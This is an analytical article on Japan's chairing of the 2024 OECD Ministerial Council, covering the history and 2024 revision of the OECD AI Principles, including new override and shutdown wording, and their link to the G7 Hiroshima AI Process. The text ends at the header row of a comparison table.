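# Japan's chairing of the 2024 OECD Ministerial Council and the revised OECD AI Principles

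## From Japan's 2016 proposal to the Hiroshima AI Process

On 3 May 2024, at a Paris meeting chaired by Japan, the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted revised OECD AI Principles. The Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Japan had pressed for international AI guidelines since 2016. In 2023, while chairing the G7 group of large industrial democracies, it had begun a separate process on the most advanced AI systems, the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan used the Paris meeting to link that process to the OECD Principles.

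### The OECD and its Recommendations

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation with 38 member countries that produces economic analysis and shared policy standards. Its founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), sets out the aims of economic growth, employment, financial stability and wider world trade, and commits members to developing their resources in science and technology. The Council governs the OECD. According to the OECD, it has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, and the Secretary-General, the organisation's chief official, normally chairs it.

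The Council meets once a year at the level of ministers to discuss major policy problems and set the OECD's priorities for the coming year. Under Article 8 of the Convention, the Council designates a chair and two vice-chairs for its ministerial sessions each year, and the same chair may serve one further consecutive term. The chair has rotated among countries since the beginning, and the list in the OECD's *Elections for 1999* (1999) starts with Canada in 1961–62, Norway in 1963 and the Netherlands in 1964. Japan chaired the 2024 meeting, its first time in ten years, in the 60th year of its membership, according to *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

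The chair cannot impose a text. Under the OECD Convention, members make recommendations by mutual agreement, and each member has one vote. If a member abstains, the others can still make the recommendation, but it does not apply to that member.

The AI Principles take the form of a Recommendation, a kind of OECD legal instrument that is not legally binding, unlike a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. In the notes to the current text of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD describes Recommendations as a political commitment and expects that Adherents "will do their best to implement them". Adherents are the governments that have signed up, whether or not they belong to the OECD.

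### Takamatsu and the start of the OECD's work on AI

On 29 and 30 April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) in Takamatsu for their first meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's communications minister, chaired the meeting and proposed that the G7 lead international discussions towards guidelines for AI research and development. According to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation from her ministry, the guidelines were to be "non-regulatory and non-binding", and Japan had circulated a tentative list of eight principles beforehand. The Japan Times (2016) reported that they included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy.

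It is less clear how much the other ministers accepted. Tsuchiya wrote that they agreed to the proposal, but Takaichi said at the time, in The Japan Times, only that the call for further discussion had met with general support. The joint declaration (G7, 2016) fits Takaichi's account better. AI appears once in its 34 paragraphs, in a list of emerging technologies with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics, and the ministers adopted no AI principles.

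Takaichi brought the OECD into the proposal from the start. At the closing press conference of the 2016 G7 meeting in Takamatsu, she said that the group should work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, both observers at the meeting, to assess the effects of AI and draw up principles for its development. Edward Vaizey, the British minister, called the Japanese approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles.

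Eight years later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications claimed in its report on the Paris meeting that the OECD began to study AI in response to Japan's recommendations at Takamatsu. The OECD's history of the Principles does not mention Takamatsu. It begins with the OECD's Technology Foresight Forum in Paris on 17 November 2016, just over six months after the G7 meeting.

The minutes of that forum, the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), support much of the Japanese claim. (CDEP is the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, in which member governments handle digital matters.) Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, thanked the Japanese ministry for its support and "for encouraging the OECD to look at public policy considerations" around AI. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University recalled Takaichi's proposal and presented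 the eight draft principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. According to the minutes, they were modelled on the OECD's own privacy guidelines. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the day by outlining a plan for analytical work and a conference in 2017, then possibly a draft Council Recommendation in 2018, building on work in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and the private sector.

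But the Takamatsu meeting was only one reason for the forum. The OECD had organised such events since 2005, according to its page on the *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), and the committee's delegates chose a new subject every two years. Wyckoff also pointed to interest from the White House and to a new industry partnership on AI. Japan was an early and effective advocate, and the forum's hosts thanked it for that, but it is more accurate to say that Japan encouraged the forum than that it set it off.

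In July 2017, an advisory group under Japan's communications ministry finished a fuller set of draft guidelines, which added a ninth principle on collaboration between systems. That September, G7 ministers meeting in Turin referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu", in a passage that Tsuchiya reproduces. In October, the communications ministry and the OECD held the conference that Carblanc had announced.

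### The Principles of 2019

In May 2018 the digital economy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what principles would foster trust in AI. More than 50 people joined it, from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. They met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. All 36 member countries at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*.

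The original text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
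2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its outcomes.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems.

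The second part holds five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, including ways of sharing data and knowledge.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use.
4. Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
5. Co-operate internationally on trustworthy AI.

Much of the Japanese list appears in the OECD's 2019 principles. Transparency, security, safety and accountability are all in the titles of principles, and privacy comes under the second. Unlike the Japanese guidelines, which were for developers, the OECD principles also addressed those who deploy and run AI systems. Controllability, which The Japan Times had put first, did not get its own principle. The closest wording in 2019 was under the second principle, which gave "capacity for human determination"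 as an example of a safeguard. The OECD did not add an explicit provision on overriding systems that misbehave until the 2024 revision.

Japan also chaired the G20 in 2019, a wider group of large economies that includes China and India. The trade and digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June under three Japanese ministers, little more than two weeks after the OECD's vote. They annexed a set of G20 AI Principles to their statement, and the leaders welcomed these at the Osaka summit later that month. The annex uses the OECD's wording almost throughout, but its commitment is weaker. In it, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations, which tell governments what to do. The ministers also described the principles as non-binding in their statement. Even so, Japan had brought the text to governments that had no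 part in adopting it at the OECD.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

By 2023 attention had moved to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Japan again chaired the G7, and at the Hiroshima summit in May the leaders directed their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the civil society group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), gives a timeline of the steps that followed. On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, a set of 11 guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct with 11 actions. On 1 December the G7's digital and technology ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) explains that the code is an integral part of this framework.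 The December documents also included guiding principles for all AI actors, not only developers.

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments presented the actions as a living document that builds on the OECD AI Principles. The code is narrower than the Principles in whom it addresses and far more specific in what it asks. Developers should:

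1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release, with both internal and independent outside testing;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment, and deal with them;
3. publish the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of every significant new release;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
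5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, including protection of model weights, the learned parameters that make up a trained model;
7. where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks;
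9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. contribute to international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most detailed. In testing, developers should pay attention to whether a system lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also covers models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and discrimination, disinformation, and single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The 2019 Principles have no comparable list and cover risks only under broad headings such as privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

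The code is voluntary, and the G7 set no risk threshold above which a system should not be released. The code includes a general statement that systems posing substantial risks to safety, security or human rights are "not acceptable", but each developer has to judge when a system poses such risks. Jurisdictions may carry out the 11 actions in their own ways, and none of the actions deals expressly with shutting down a system that misbehaves. The governments promised only to work with the OECD and others on proposals for tools to monitor compliance. That work led to the Reporting Framework of 2025.

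### A new definition of an AI system

While the G7 was finishing the code, the OECD was preparing its five-year review of the Principles. Its digital economy committee saw a "window of opportunity" to update the definition of an AI system early. The committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November, nine days after the G7 leaders' statement. The five principles and five recommendations did not change (OECD, 2023).

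The definition matters because it decides what the Principles cover. Both versions begin with a "machine-based system". They differ as follows:

| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A given set of human-defined objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| Input | No mention | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
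| What the outputs can influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Differences between systems | Level of autonomy | Level of autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment |

Adding "content" to the list of outputs made clear that generative AI falls under the Principles. Under the old wording, a reader could have argued that a chatbot's essay was not a prediction, recommendation or decision. The change to objectives accounts for the fact that nobody writes down in advance everything a system trained on large amounts of data will in effect pursue. The OECD explained the remaining edits by noting that input may come from people or machines, that some systems continue to change after release, and that "physical" is clearer than "real" and matches the language of other international processes.

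Lawmakers soon used much the same definition in Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act and Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, both from 2024. The Act is legally binding, and the Convention binds the states that ratify it, so wording from a non-binding Recommendation now helps determine where legal duties begin.

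## The five-year review and the new wording

### How the OECD prepared the revision

The 2019 Principles required the OECD Council's digital economy committee to report within five years on how governments were carrying them out. The deadline was 22 May 2024, less than three weeks after the ministerial meeting that Japan chaired. Only the report was required, so the Council did not have to revise the Principles.

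The committee, by then renamed the Digital Policy Committee, prepared the review through its Working Party on AI Governance, created in 2022. Much of the material already existed, because the OECD had since 2020 asked national contact points twice a year to report their AI policies for a public database, and the committee had approved progress reports in 2021 and 2023. In December 2023 the working party's delegates received a questionnaire about whether the Principles were still relevant, what their governments found hard to implement and how those governments had publicised the Principles at home.

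The five-year review produced the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), dated 24 April, nine days before ministers adopted the new text. The committee based its draft revisions on the conclusions of this report to Council. The body responsible for the Principles therefore reviewed them itself, without an outside evaluator acting as an auditor would.

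The Report's evidence consists mostly of policy counts. By January 2024, 41 Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, about 850 from the 46 Adherent countries and the European Union. The OECD found progress on all ten Principles.

These figures show that governments were active, but they are weak evidence that the Principles prompted the initiatives or that the policies worked. Governments reported the initiatives themselves, about 170 came from jurisdictions that had not signed up to the Principles, and the OECD noted that few countries were monitoring and evaluating their strategies. National documents that draw on the Principles are better evidence of influence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported using the Principles in their AI strategies, and Israel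 and the United Kingdom based their own cross-sector principles on them.

### What governments feared

The questionnaire also asked about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Governments put productivity first among the opportunities, followed closely by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. According to the OECD, most Adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, and most also named safety, bias and discrimination. The chart of opportunities drew on 17 respondents and the chart of risks on only seven. If the OECD's summary of the risks is based on that chart, "most Adherents" could mean as few as four governments.

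The OECD took these questions from an earlier survey of G7 members for the Hiroshima AI Process, which it reported in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (OECD, 2023). G7 ministers summarised the findings in a statement on 7 September 2023 (G7, 2023). Members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They saw opportunities in productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, healthcare and the climate crisis. Canada's Privacy Commissioner said that disinformation worried the G7 ministers most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In further remarks on openparliament.ca, the Commissioner said copyright and bias were also among the top risks.

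The two surveys agree about disinformation, but they are not independent evidence, because all seven G7 countries are also Adherents. The G7 survey matters more as a way for the Hiroshima AI Process to influence the revision before the Paris meeting. In the 2024 Report to Council, the OECD cited the G7's priorities as a reason for adding privacy to the title of a principle and for mentioning disinformation.

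### Misinformation, misuse and human oversight

The OECD judged the Principles still "fit for purpose overall" and proposed additions. Its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore keeps the structure of five principles and five recommendations. The most important new wording is in principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, and principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety.

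Clause 1.2(a) sets out the values that AI actors should respect. The 2024 version adds a call to address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" without infringing free expression or other rights under international law. Ministers defined neither term in the Principles. Misinformation is false content that people pass on without meaning to deceive, such as a chatbot's invented answer, while disinformation is meant to deceive. The OECD said it made the addition because generative AI produces increasingly convincing false content, which could distort public debate and markets, incite violence and threaten democratic processes.

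"Amplified" is narrower than this reasoning suggests, since the OECD was worried about the creation of synthetic content as well as its spread. The word clearly fits a recommendation algorithm that pushes a rumour to millions of users, even if a person wrote the rumour. It fits less well when AI fabricates an image and people then share it by hand, although making disinformation easier to produce arguably amplifies it too.

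Clause 1.2(b), on safeguards, gave "capacity for human determination" as its example in 2019 and "human agency and oversight" in 2024. The 2024 text also extends the safeguards to risks from use outside a system's intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse. The OECD explained that people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned, use them maliciously for cyberattacks or disinformation, or misuse them by mistake. The 2019 text had mentioned only foreseeable misuse, and only under safety.

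The OECD gave no separate reason for replacing "determination" with "oversight". The new word is arguably weaker, since a person can oversee a decision that a machine makes, whereas "determination" suggests that the person makes it. The adopted clause is also softer than the Report, in which the OECD had suggested "robust" mechanisms "including" human agency and oversight. The final text omits "robust" and replaces "including" with "such as", so human oversight remains an example of a safeguard, not a requirement in every case.

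### Shutdown and information integrity

Clause 1.4(b) is entirely new. It calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The 2019 text noted, in its definition of a system's lifecycle, that the decision to retire a system could come at any point during operation, but it did not call for anyone to ensure that this was possible.

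The word "safely" was not in the Report's proposal. It is a sensible addition, because switching off a system that controls a power grid, for example, could itself cause harm.

The OECD traced the clause, the best-known addition of 2024, to the debate about humans losing control of AI, which it called a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It did not cite Japan's 2016 proposal, which had included controllability, or the Hiroshima code of conduct.

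*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post that presents its authors' own views, says the Principles address "tangible AI risks" and not hypothetical scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the origin of clause 1.4(b), since many people in 2024 regarded loss of control as hypothetical. But the clause does not depend on such a scenario, because "undesired behaviour" also covers a customer service chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

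Clause 1.4(c), also new, calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity while ensuring respect for freedom of expression". The OECD described information integrity in terms of people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and plural sources of information. This is broader than clause 1.2(a). For example, a search assistant that answered political questions only from one party's website might never state a falsehood, but its users would not get plural sources.

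In both new clauses, ministers wrote that mechanisms "should be in place" without saying who must provide them. The developer, the company that deploys the system and the platform that carries its output could each expect another to do so. In 2019, principle 1.4 gave "AI actors" duties on traceability and risk management. The OECD later moved those duties, along with the term "AI actors", to the principle on accountability, so principle 1.4 no longer mentions AI actors.

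Other parts of the text partly fill the gap. The Council calls on all AI actors to implement every principle according to their roles, and clause 1.5(a) makes them accountable for doing so. It is still unclear who does what when, for example, a developer lets anyone download its model and so cannot switch off the copies.

The qualifications also leave room for discretion. Mechanisms for override and shutdown should exist "as appropriate", and those for information integrity "where technically feasible". The Principles contain no test of what is appropriate or feasible and designate no body to apply one, so in practice companies and governments judge for themselves. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a spelling checker has little need for an emergency stop and no technique can identify every falsehood.

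In its background note to the current text, the OECD describes the clause as covering systems that people can override, repair or decommission safely "by human interaction". The clause does not contain those words, and an automatic cut-off with no person involved would satisfy it as written. One can argue for a human role by reading the clause together with 1.2(b), because the Council asks readers to consider the principles as a whole. The note is weaker support because the OECD warns that such material does not necessarily reflect its members' official views.

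### The other changes

The remaining changes are smaller, and several only make explicit what governments were already discussing.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (1.3) | General understanding of AI systems; people affected can understand the outcome | Adds capabilities and limitations, and plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic "where feasible and useful" | To clarify what AI actors should disclose |
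| Traceability and risk management | Under safety (1.4) | Under accountability (1.5), with responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users | They apply to all the principles and to a system's whole lifecycle |
| Intellectual property (1.5) | Not among the listed risks | Listed, together with labour rights | Generative AI had greatly increased concern |
| Environment (1.1) | Sustainable development and protection of natural environments | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Its importance had grown since 2019 |
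| Interoperable governance (2.3) | No mention | Governments should co-operate within and across jurisdictions to promote it | AI policies were multiplying worldwide |

The 2019 text called for plain information about factors and logic to be given to people whom a system had adversely affected, so that they could challenge the outcome. The 2024 text makes a trade-off by extending this to everyone affected, but only where providing the information is feasible and useful. People who want to challenge an output should still get information that enables them to do so. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the change the other way round, but a comparison of the two texts does not support that reading.

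Giardini and Fritz work with Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, and had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD's principles. When the revision moved risk to the accountability principle, they reclassified the requirements on risk to match. Accountability's share of the total rose to 32%, although national laws had not changed. Anyone who uses the Principles to compare countries over time therefore needs to check which version the figures use.

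The OECD used "interoperable governance" to mean rules that differ but are compatible and can deal with common problems. The Report's own survey of legislation showed why such rules were needed. The European Union, Canada and Brazil were proposing AI laws that cut across all sectors, while the United Kingdom and Israel preferred to leave regulation to each sector's authorities. In the new wording, the OECD asks governments to make such systems work together and does not choose between them.

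### A false video before an election

A hypothetical case shows what the revision changes. Two days before an election, someone uses a commercial video generator to make a clip in which a candidate appears to withdraw. A social media platform's recommendation algorithm then shows it to a million people.

Under the 2019 text, it was debatable whether a video was an "output" until the new definition of November 2023 made clear that it was. AI actors had to respect democratic values, and systems had to function appropriately under foreseeable misuse, so one could argue that the generator's operator should have expected such clips and guarded against them. But the safety principle dealt with "unreasonable safety risk", which does not obviously include a misled electorate. The transparency principle was also of limited help, because it covered people's interactions with AI systems, and a voter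 watching a clip is not clearly interacting with the generator.

The 2024 text requires much less inference:

- Under clause 1.2(a), the platform should address the disinformation that its algorithm has amplified.
- Under 1.2(b), the generator's operator should have safeguards against intentional misuse. It might block requests to imitate real candidates.
- Clause 1.4(c) supports labels or hidden marks on AI-made video, where technically feasible.
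- Under 1.4(b), it should be possible to suspend the generator if it keeps producing such clips.
- Clause 1.5(c) encourages the two companies to co-operate in managing the risk.

The person who made the clip may still fall outside most of these provisions, because someone who only uses a system may not count as an AI actor. Clause 1.5(c) lists "AI system users" separately. No clause requires the platform to remove the clip, sets a time limit or provides a penalty. The revision gives the candidate a much clearer standard to cite, but with two days left before the vote, the candidate would have to rely on national law or the companies' own policies.

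### The complaint that the Principles are too general

Some Adherents had raised a similar problem in their answers to the questionnaire. Their main difficulty was turning broad, values-based principles into practical measures, but they also lacked technical knowledge and money. They asked for detailed guidelines, technical standards, certification and ways to monitor progress. Several thought the Principles could not deal with AI's risks without further measures such as regulation.

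The complaint was stronger for the most advanced systems. Some Adherents wanted the OECD to assess whether the Principles applied to "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and to foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. One said more work might be needed to find out how effective the Principles were against risks from frontier models, and called for additional standards and assurance methods, which check that a system does what its developer promises.

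*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post, defended general wording. It argued that countries differ in culture, economy and capacity, and that a non-binding text lets each government adapt the Principles at a pace it can manage. It also argued that more prescriptive initiatives would be less flexible as the technology changed. The range of governments that use the Principles is evidence for this view. The European Union could adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system in a binding law while the United Kingdom used the Principles for non-binding guidance, and one of them might not have used a more detailed text.

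The Adherents had accepted the Principles and wanted to know how to apply them; they were not asking for identical laws. The OECD could explain this in separate guidance without making the Recommendation any less flexible. It already provided some help through a catalogue of more than 700 tools for trustworthy AI, and in the revised text the Council told the committee to develop further practical guidance.

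The complaint about frontier systems still stands. Clause 1.4(b) is relevant to them, but it has no capability threshold, no required test and no standard for judging whether a shutdown mechanism is adequate. The timetable for future reviews is also looser than some Adherents wanted, as they had stressed the importance of regular reviews. The 2019 text required reports "regularly" after the first five years. Under the 2024 text, the next report is due by May 2029 and later ones at least every ten years, although the committee may report sooner.

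### The tension with freedom of expression

A different objection to the new wording on false information is that a company trying to show it is addressing misinformation may remove too much, including satire, honest mistakes and claims that later prove true. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis of the G7's work by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists excessive blocking and restriction of content among AI's risks to free expression. In the election case, a filter strict enough to catch the false clip might also catch a comedian's parody of the same candidate.

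The OECD holds that the two aims support each other. In the 2024 Report to Council, it argued that information integrity is crucial to freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. Voters who cannot tell real speeches from invented ones are less able to use that freedom. Ministers also added references to freedom of expression to clauses 1.2(a) and 1.4(c). The 2019 text had listed "freedom" among its values without mentioning expression.

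These references rule out the reading that companies should fight misinformation by any means. They do not help much with hard cases, because the Principles do not specify who decides what is false or which aim prevails when the two conflict. The 2024 wording permits both labelling a video as AI-made, which informs viewers and leaves the video in place, and blocking it, which prevents people from seeing it. A government that wanted to restrict speech could cite the clause on misinformation and give little weight to the words that follow it.

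## The Paris meeting and the link to Hiroshima

The revised Principles were ready before ministers met in Paris on 2 May 2024. The OECD's *Draft Agenda* (2024), dated 30 April, listed the draft with a document number and scheduled it for the closing session, where the chair would invite ministers to adopt it. Japan's own additions were a new group of countries supporting the Hiroshima AI Process and a sentence in the ministers' joint statement linking the Hiroshima documents to the Principles.

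Japan chaired the meeting, with Mexico and the Netherlands as vice-chairs, under the theme "Co-creating the flow of change". The two-day agenda covered AI, trade, climate, economic security and the first steps towards membership for Argentina and Indonesia. According to the Cabinet Public Affairs Office's *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding His Visit to France* (2024), five Japanese ministers were each to chair a different item.

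### The launch of the Friends Group

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida joined a side event on AI at 10:55 on 2 May, before the meeting formally opened. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024), the event lasted about 20 minutes and began with a video about the Hiroshima AI Process. Kishida then said that AI urgently needed international governance, and launched the Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Its members would work to put the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct into practice.

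Kishida also promised that Japan would set up a Tokyo centre for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that Canada and France founded to carry out research and pilot projects. The centre has since opened, and its work includes the *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, 2025). He also pledged support for technology that verifies who originated a piece of content. With such a tool, a viewer could check whether a clip carrying a broadcaster's logo came from that broadcaster, though not whether the clip was true.

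Four other people spoke:

- Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, praised Japan's work on AI governance. He said it was important to implement both the Hiroshima AI Process and the revised Principles, and promised that the OECD would keep contributing.
- Alejandro Encinas Nájera, Mexico's undersecretary of foreign trade, and Grace Fu, Singapore's minister for sustainability and trade relations, welcomed the initiative and said their countries would take an active part in the group.
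- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online. He said the Hiroshima principles and code had an important role among the many initiatives on AI governance, thanked Kishida and hoped that countries of the Global South would take part.

These were friendly remarks at a launch, and the host government wrote the summary. In that summary, Altman praised the code without promising that OpenAI would follow it.

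Accounts differ on when Kishida announced the group. According to Jiji Press's *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024), he did so in his keynote speech at the opening ceremony, the first by a Japanese prime minister since Shinzo Abe's in 2014. Kishida told reporters he had announced it at the side event, so he may have mentioned it in both places. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) quoted his warning that "we must also confront the dark side of AI", such as disinformation, and noted that he had not named any of the 49 participants.

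The list published by the foreign ministry had 48 countries and the European Union. The countries included all 27 EU members and all 38 OECD members except Israel and Switzerland. The seven from outside both organisations were Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. China, Brazil and all African countries were absent.

Most of these governments had therefore already signed up to the OECD AI Principles, directly or through the European Union. Only India, Laos, Serbia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates had not, and India had supported nearly the same principles through the G20 in 2019. The Friends Group extended the Hiroshima AI Process well beyond the G7, but at its launch it included few governments that had not already signed up to the Principles.

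Joining was also easy. Japan described the group as a voluntary framework for countries that supported the "spirit" of the process. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained Australia's membership by saying that the Hiroshima framework was consistent with the country's existing approach and with other global principles it already supported. The participation of 49 governments is good evidence of diplomatic support, but it does not show that they intended to change anything at home.

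### The AI session and the adoption

The revision came up on the second day. Over lunch on 3 May, Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's communications minister, chaired a session on AI, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications confirmed afterwards. The OECD had invited more than a dozen non-member countries, including China, India and Brazil, as well as representatives of business and trade unions. The draft agenda had three guiding questions, in substance:

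1. What role should the OECD play in supporting the implementation of the Recommendation, among its members and beyond?
2. How should the OECD and its Recommendation work with discussions elsewhere, including the Hiroshima AI Process and the United Nations?
3. What should the OECD concentrate on in future, given the work of the Hiroshima AI Process, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation?

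All the questions were about what the OECD should do next, with the revised text taken as settled. Two of them also mentioned the G7's Hiroshima AI Process alongside United Nations bodies, although only seven of the OECD's 38 members belong to the G7.

The timetable left no time for drafting either. The session was to last 80 minutes, with three minutes each for Matsumoto and Cormann and two for every other speaker, which was enough to state a position but hardly enough to negotiate a clause.

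Matsumoto thanked the OECD for its help with the Hiroshima AI Process and said that people around the world would benefit from AI only if different countries' rules could work together. There is less information about what the others said. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, a set of slides by the ministry official Yoichi Iida (2024), reports that many countries welcomed a "productive synergy" between the Hiroshima AI Process and the Principles, but does not name the countries.

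The agenda listed Yoko Kamikawa, Japan's foreign minister, as chair of the closing session that afternoon. Japan's communications ministry confirmed that ministers adopted the revised Principles at that session, but did not name the chair. The 45-minute session had 16 documents on its agenda. The OECD (2024) reported that ministers also adopted revised Recommendations on state-owned enterprises and on lobbying.

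### What Japan could decide as chair

As chair, Japan could shape the theme, frame the discussion, have its own ministers preside and give a Japanese project a prominent place beside the main programme. It had less control over who spoke. A few "lead speakers" opened each session, then the vice-chairs and everyone else followed in an order that depended on protocol and the French alphabet.

The Council adopted the Principles "on the proposal of the Digital Policy Committee", according to the OECD text. Japan, as chair, did not write them and needed the other members' agreement. Kishida welcomed the update as a concrete result at the side event, a day before ministers adopted it. The final wording differs slightly from the suggestions in the 2024 Report to Council. It is unclear who made those edits or when, but the programme gave ministers no obvious opportunity to make them in Paris.

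The OECD also decided to revise the Principles well before the meeting. In an interview on 30 October 2023 for The Japan News' *OECD set to revise principles on AI in 2024* (2023), Yoshiki Takeuchi, an OECD deputy secretary-general and former Japanese vice finance minister, said he expected a revision by the end of 2024 because of generative AI. He mentioned transparency and misinformation as issues, and both are in the revised text. The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code on the day of the interview, so the OECD had decided to reopen the Principles before the code was public.

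The five-year report was due in the same month as the meeting, which is enough to explain the date of the revision. Japan may also have wanted the revision finished in time for the meeting it was chairing.

### Paragraph 9 of the ministers' statement

Japan's role as chair is easier to see in the joint statement. In paragraph 9 of the OECD's *2024 Ministerial Council Statement* (2024), ministers welcomed the revision and asked the OECD to support its implementation internationally. They recognised that the Hiroshima guiding principles and code "complement the implementation of the Recommendation". On that basis, they supported the Hiroshima AI Process, called for AI governance frameworks that can work together, and welcomed the countries that had joined the Friends Group.

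The phrase "complement the implementation" describes the code as an aid to carrying out the Principles. It leaves open whether the code influenced their wording. Ministers also did not say that a company following the code would satisfy the Principles, or that Adherents had to apply the code.

The phrase makes most sense for the developers of the largest models. Under principle 1.4, their systems should be "robust, secure and safe", and they can turn to the code for particular risks to test for. A bank that uses a simple model to score loan applications gets much less from the code, because the G7 wrote it for developers of the most advanced systems. The link therefore only partly answered the Adherents who had found the Principles too general.

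The paragraph gave the Hiroshima AI Process wider political support than the Friends Group alone provided. The statement came from 42 countries, including all OECD members, and the European Union. Israel and Switzerland supported the process in the statement, although they were not on the first list of Friends. Governments that had no seat in the G7 negotiations had now endorsed the result in a joint text, which Japan could cite when it approached other countries.

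Elsewhere in the paragraph, ministers said they wanted the OECD to contribute to AI discussions at the United Nations, the G20 and the coming AI summits in Seoul and Paris, with a focus on false information and algorithmic bias. They asked for an action plan on AI in the labour market and encouraged work on data flows between countries. They did not mention loss of control over AI or the new provision on shutting systems down. In this paragraph at least, their concerns were closer to those G7 ministers had listed in 2023.

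### The revised Principles beside the Hiroshima code

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications went further than the joint statement, saying that the OECD's discussions of generative AI during the review were "conducted in alignment with the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process". Matsumoto had made the same point from the chair. If the alignment was close, the revised text should show the influence of the Hiroshima code of conduct.

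The table matches each of the code's 11 actions with the closest wording in the 2024 Principles. The last column matters most because the G7 built the code on the existing Principles, so a similarity is not evidence of Hiroshima's influence if the OECD already had the idea in 2019.

| Hiroshima action | Closest wording in the 2024 Principles | In the 2019 text? |
|---|---|---|
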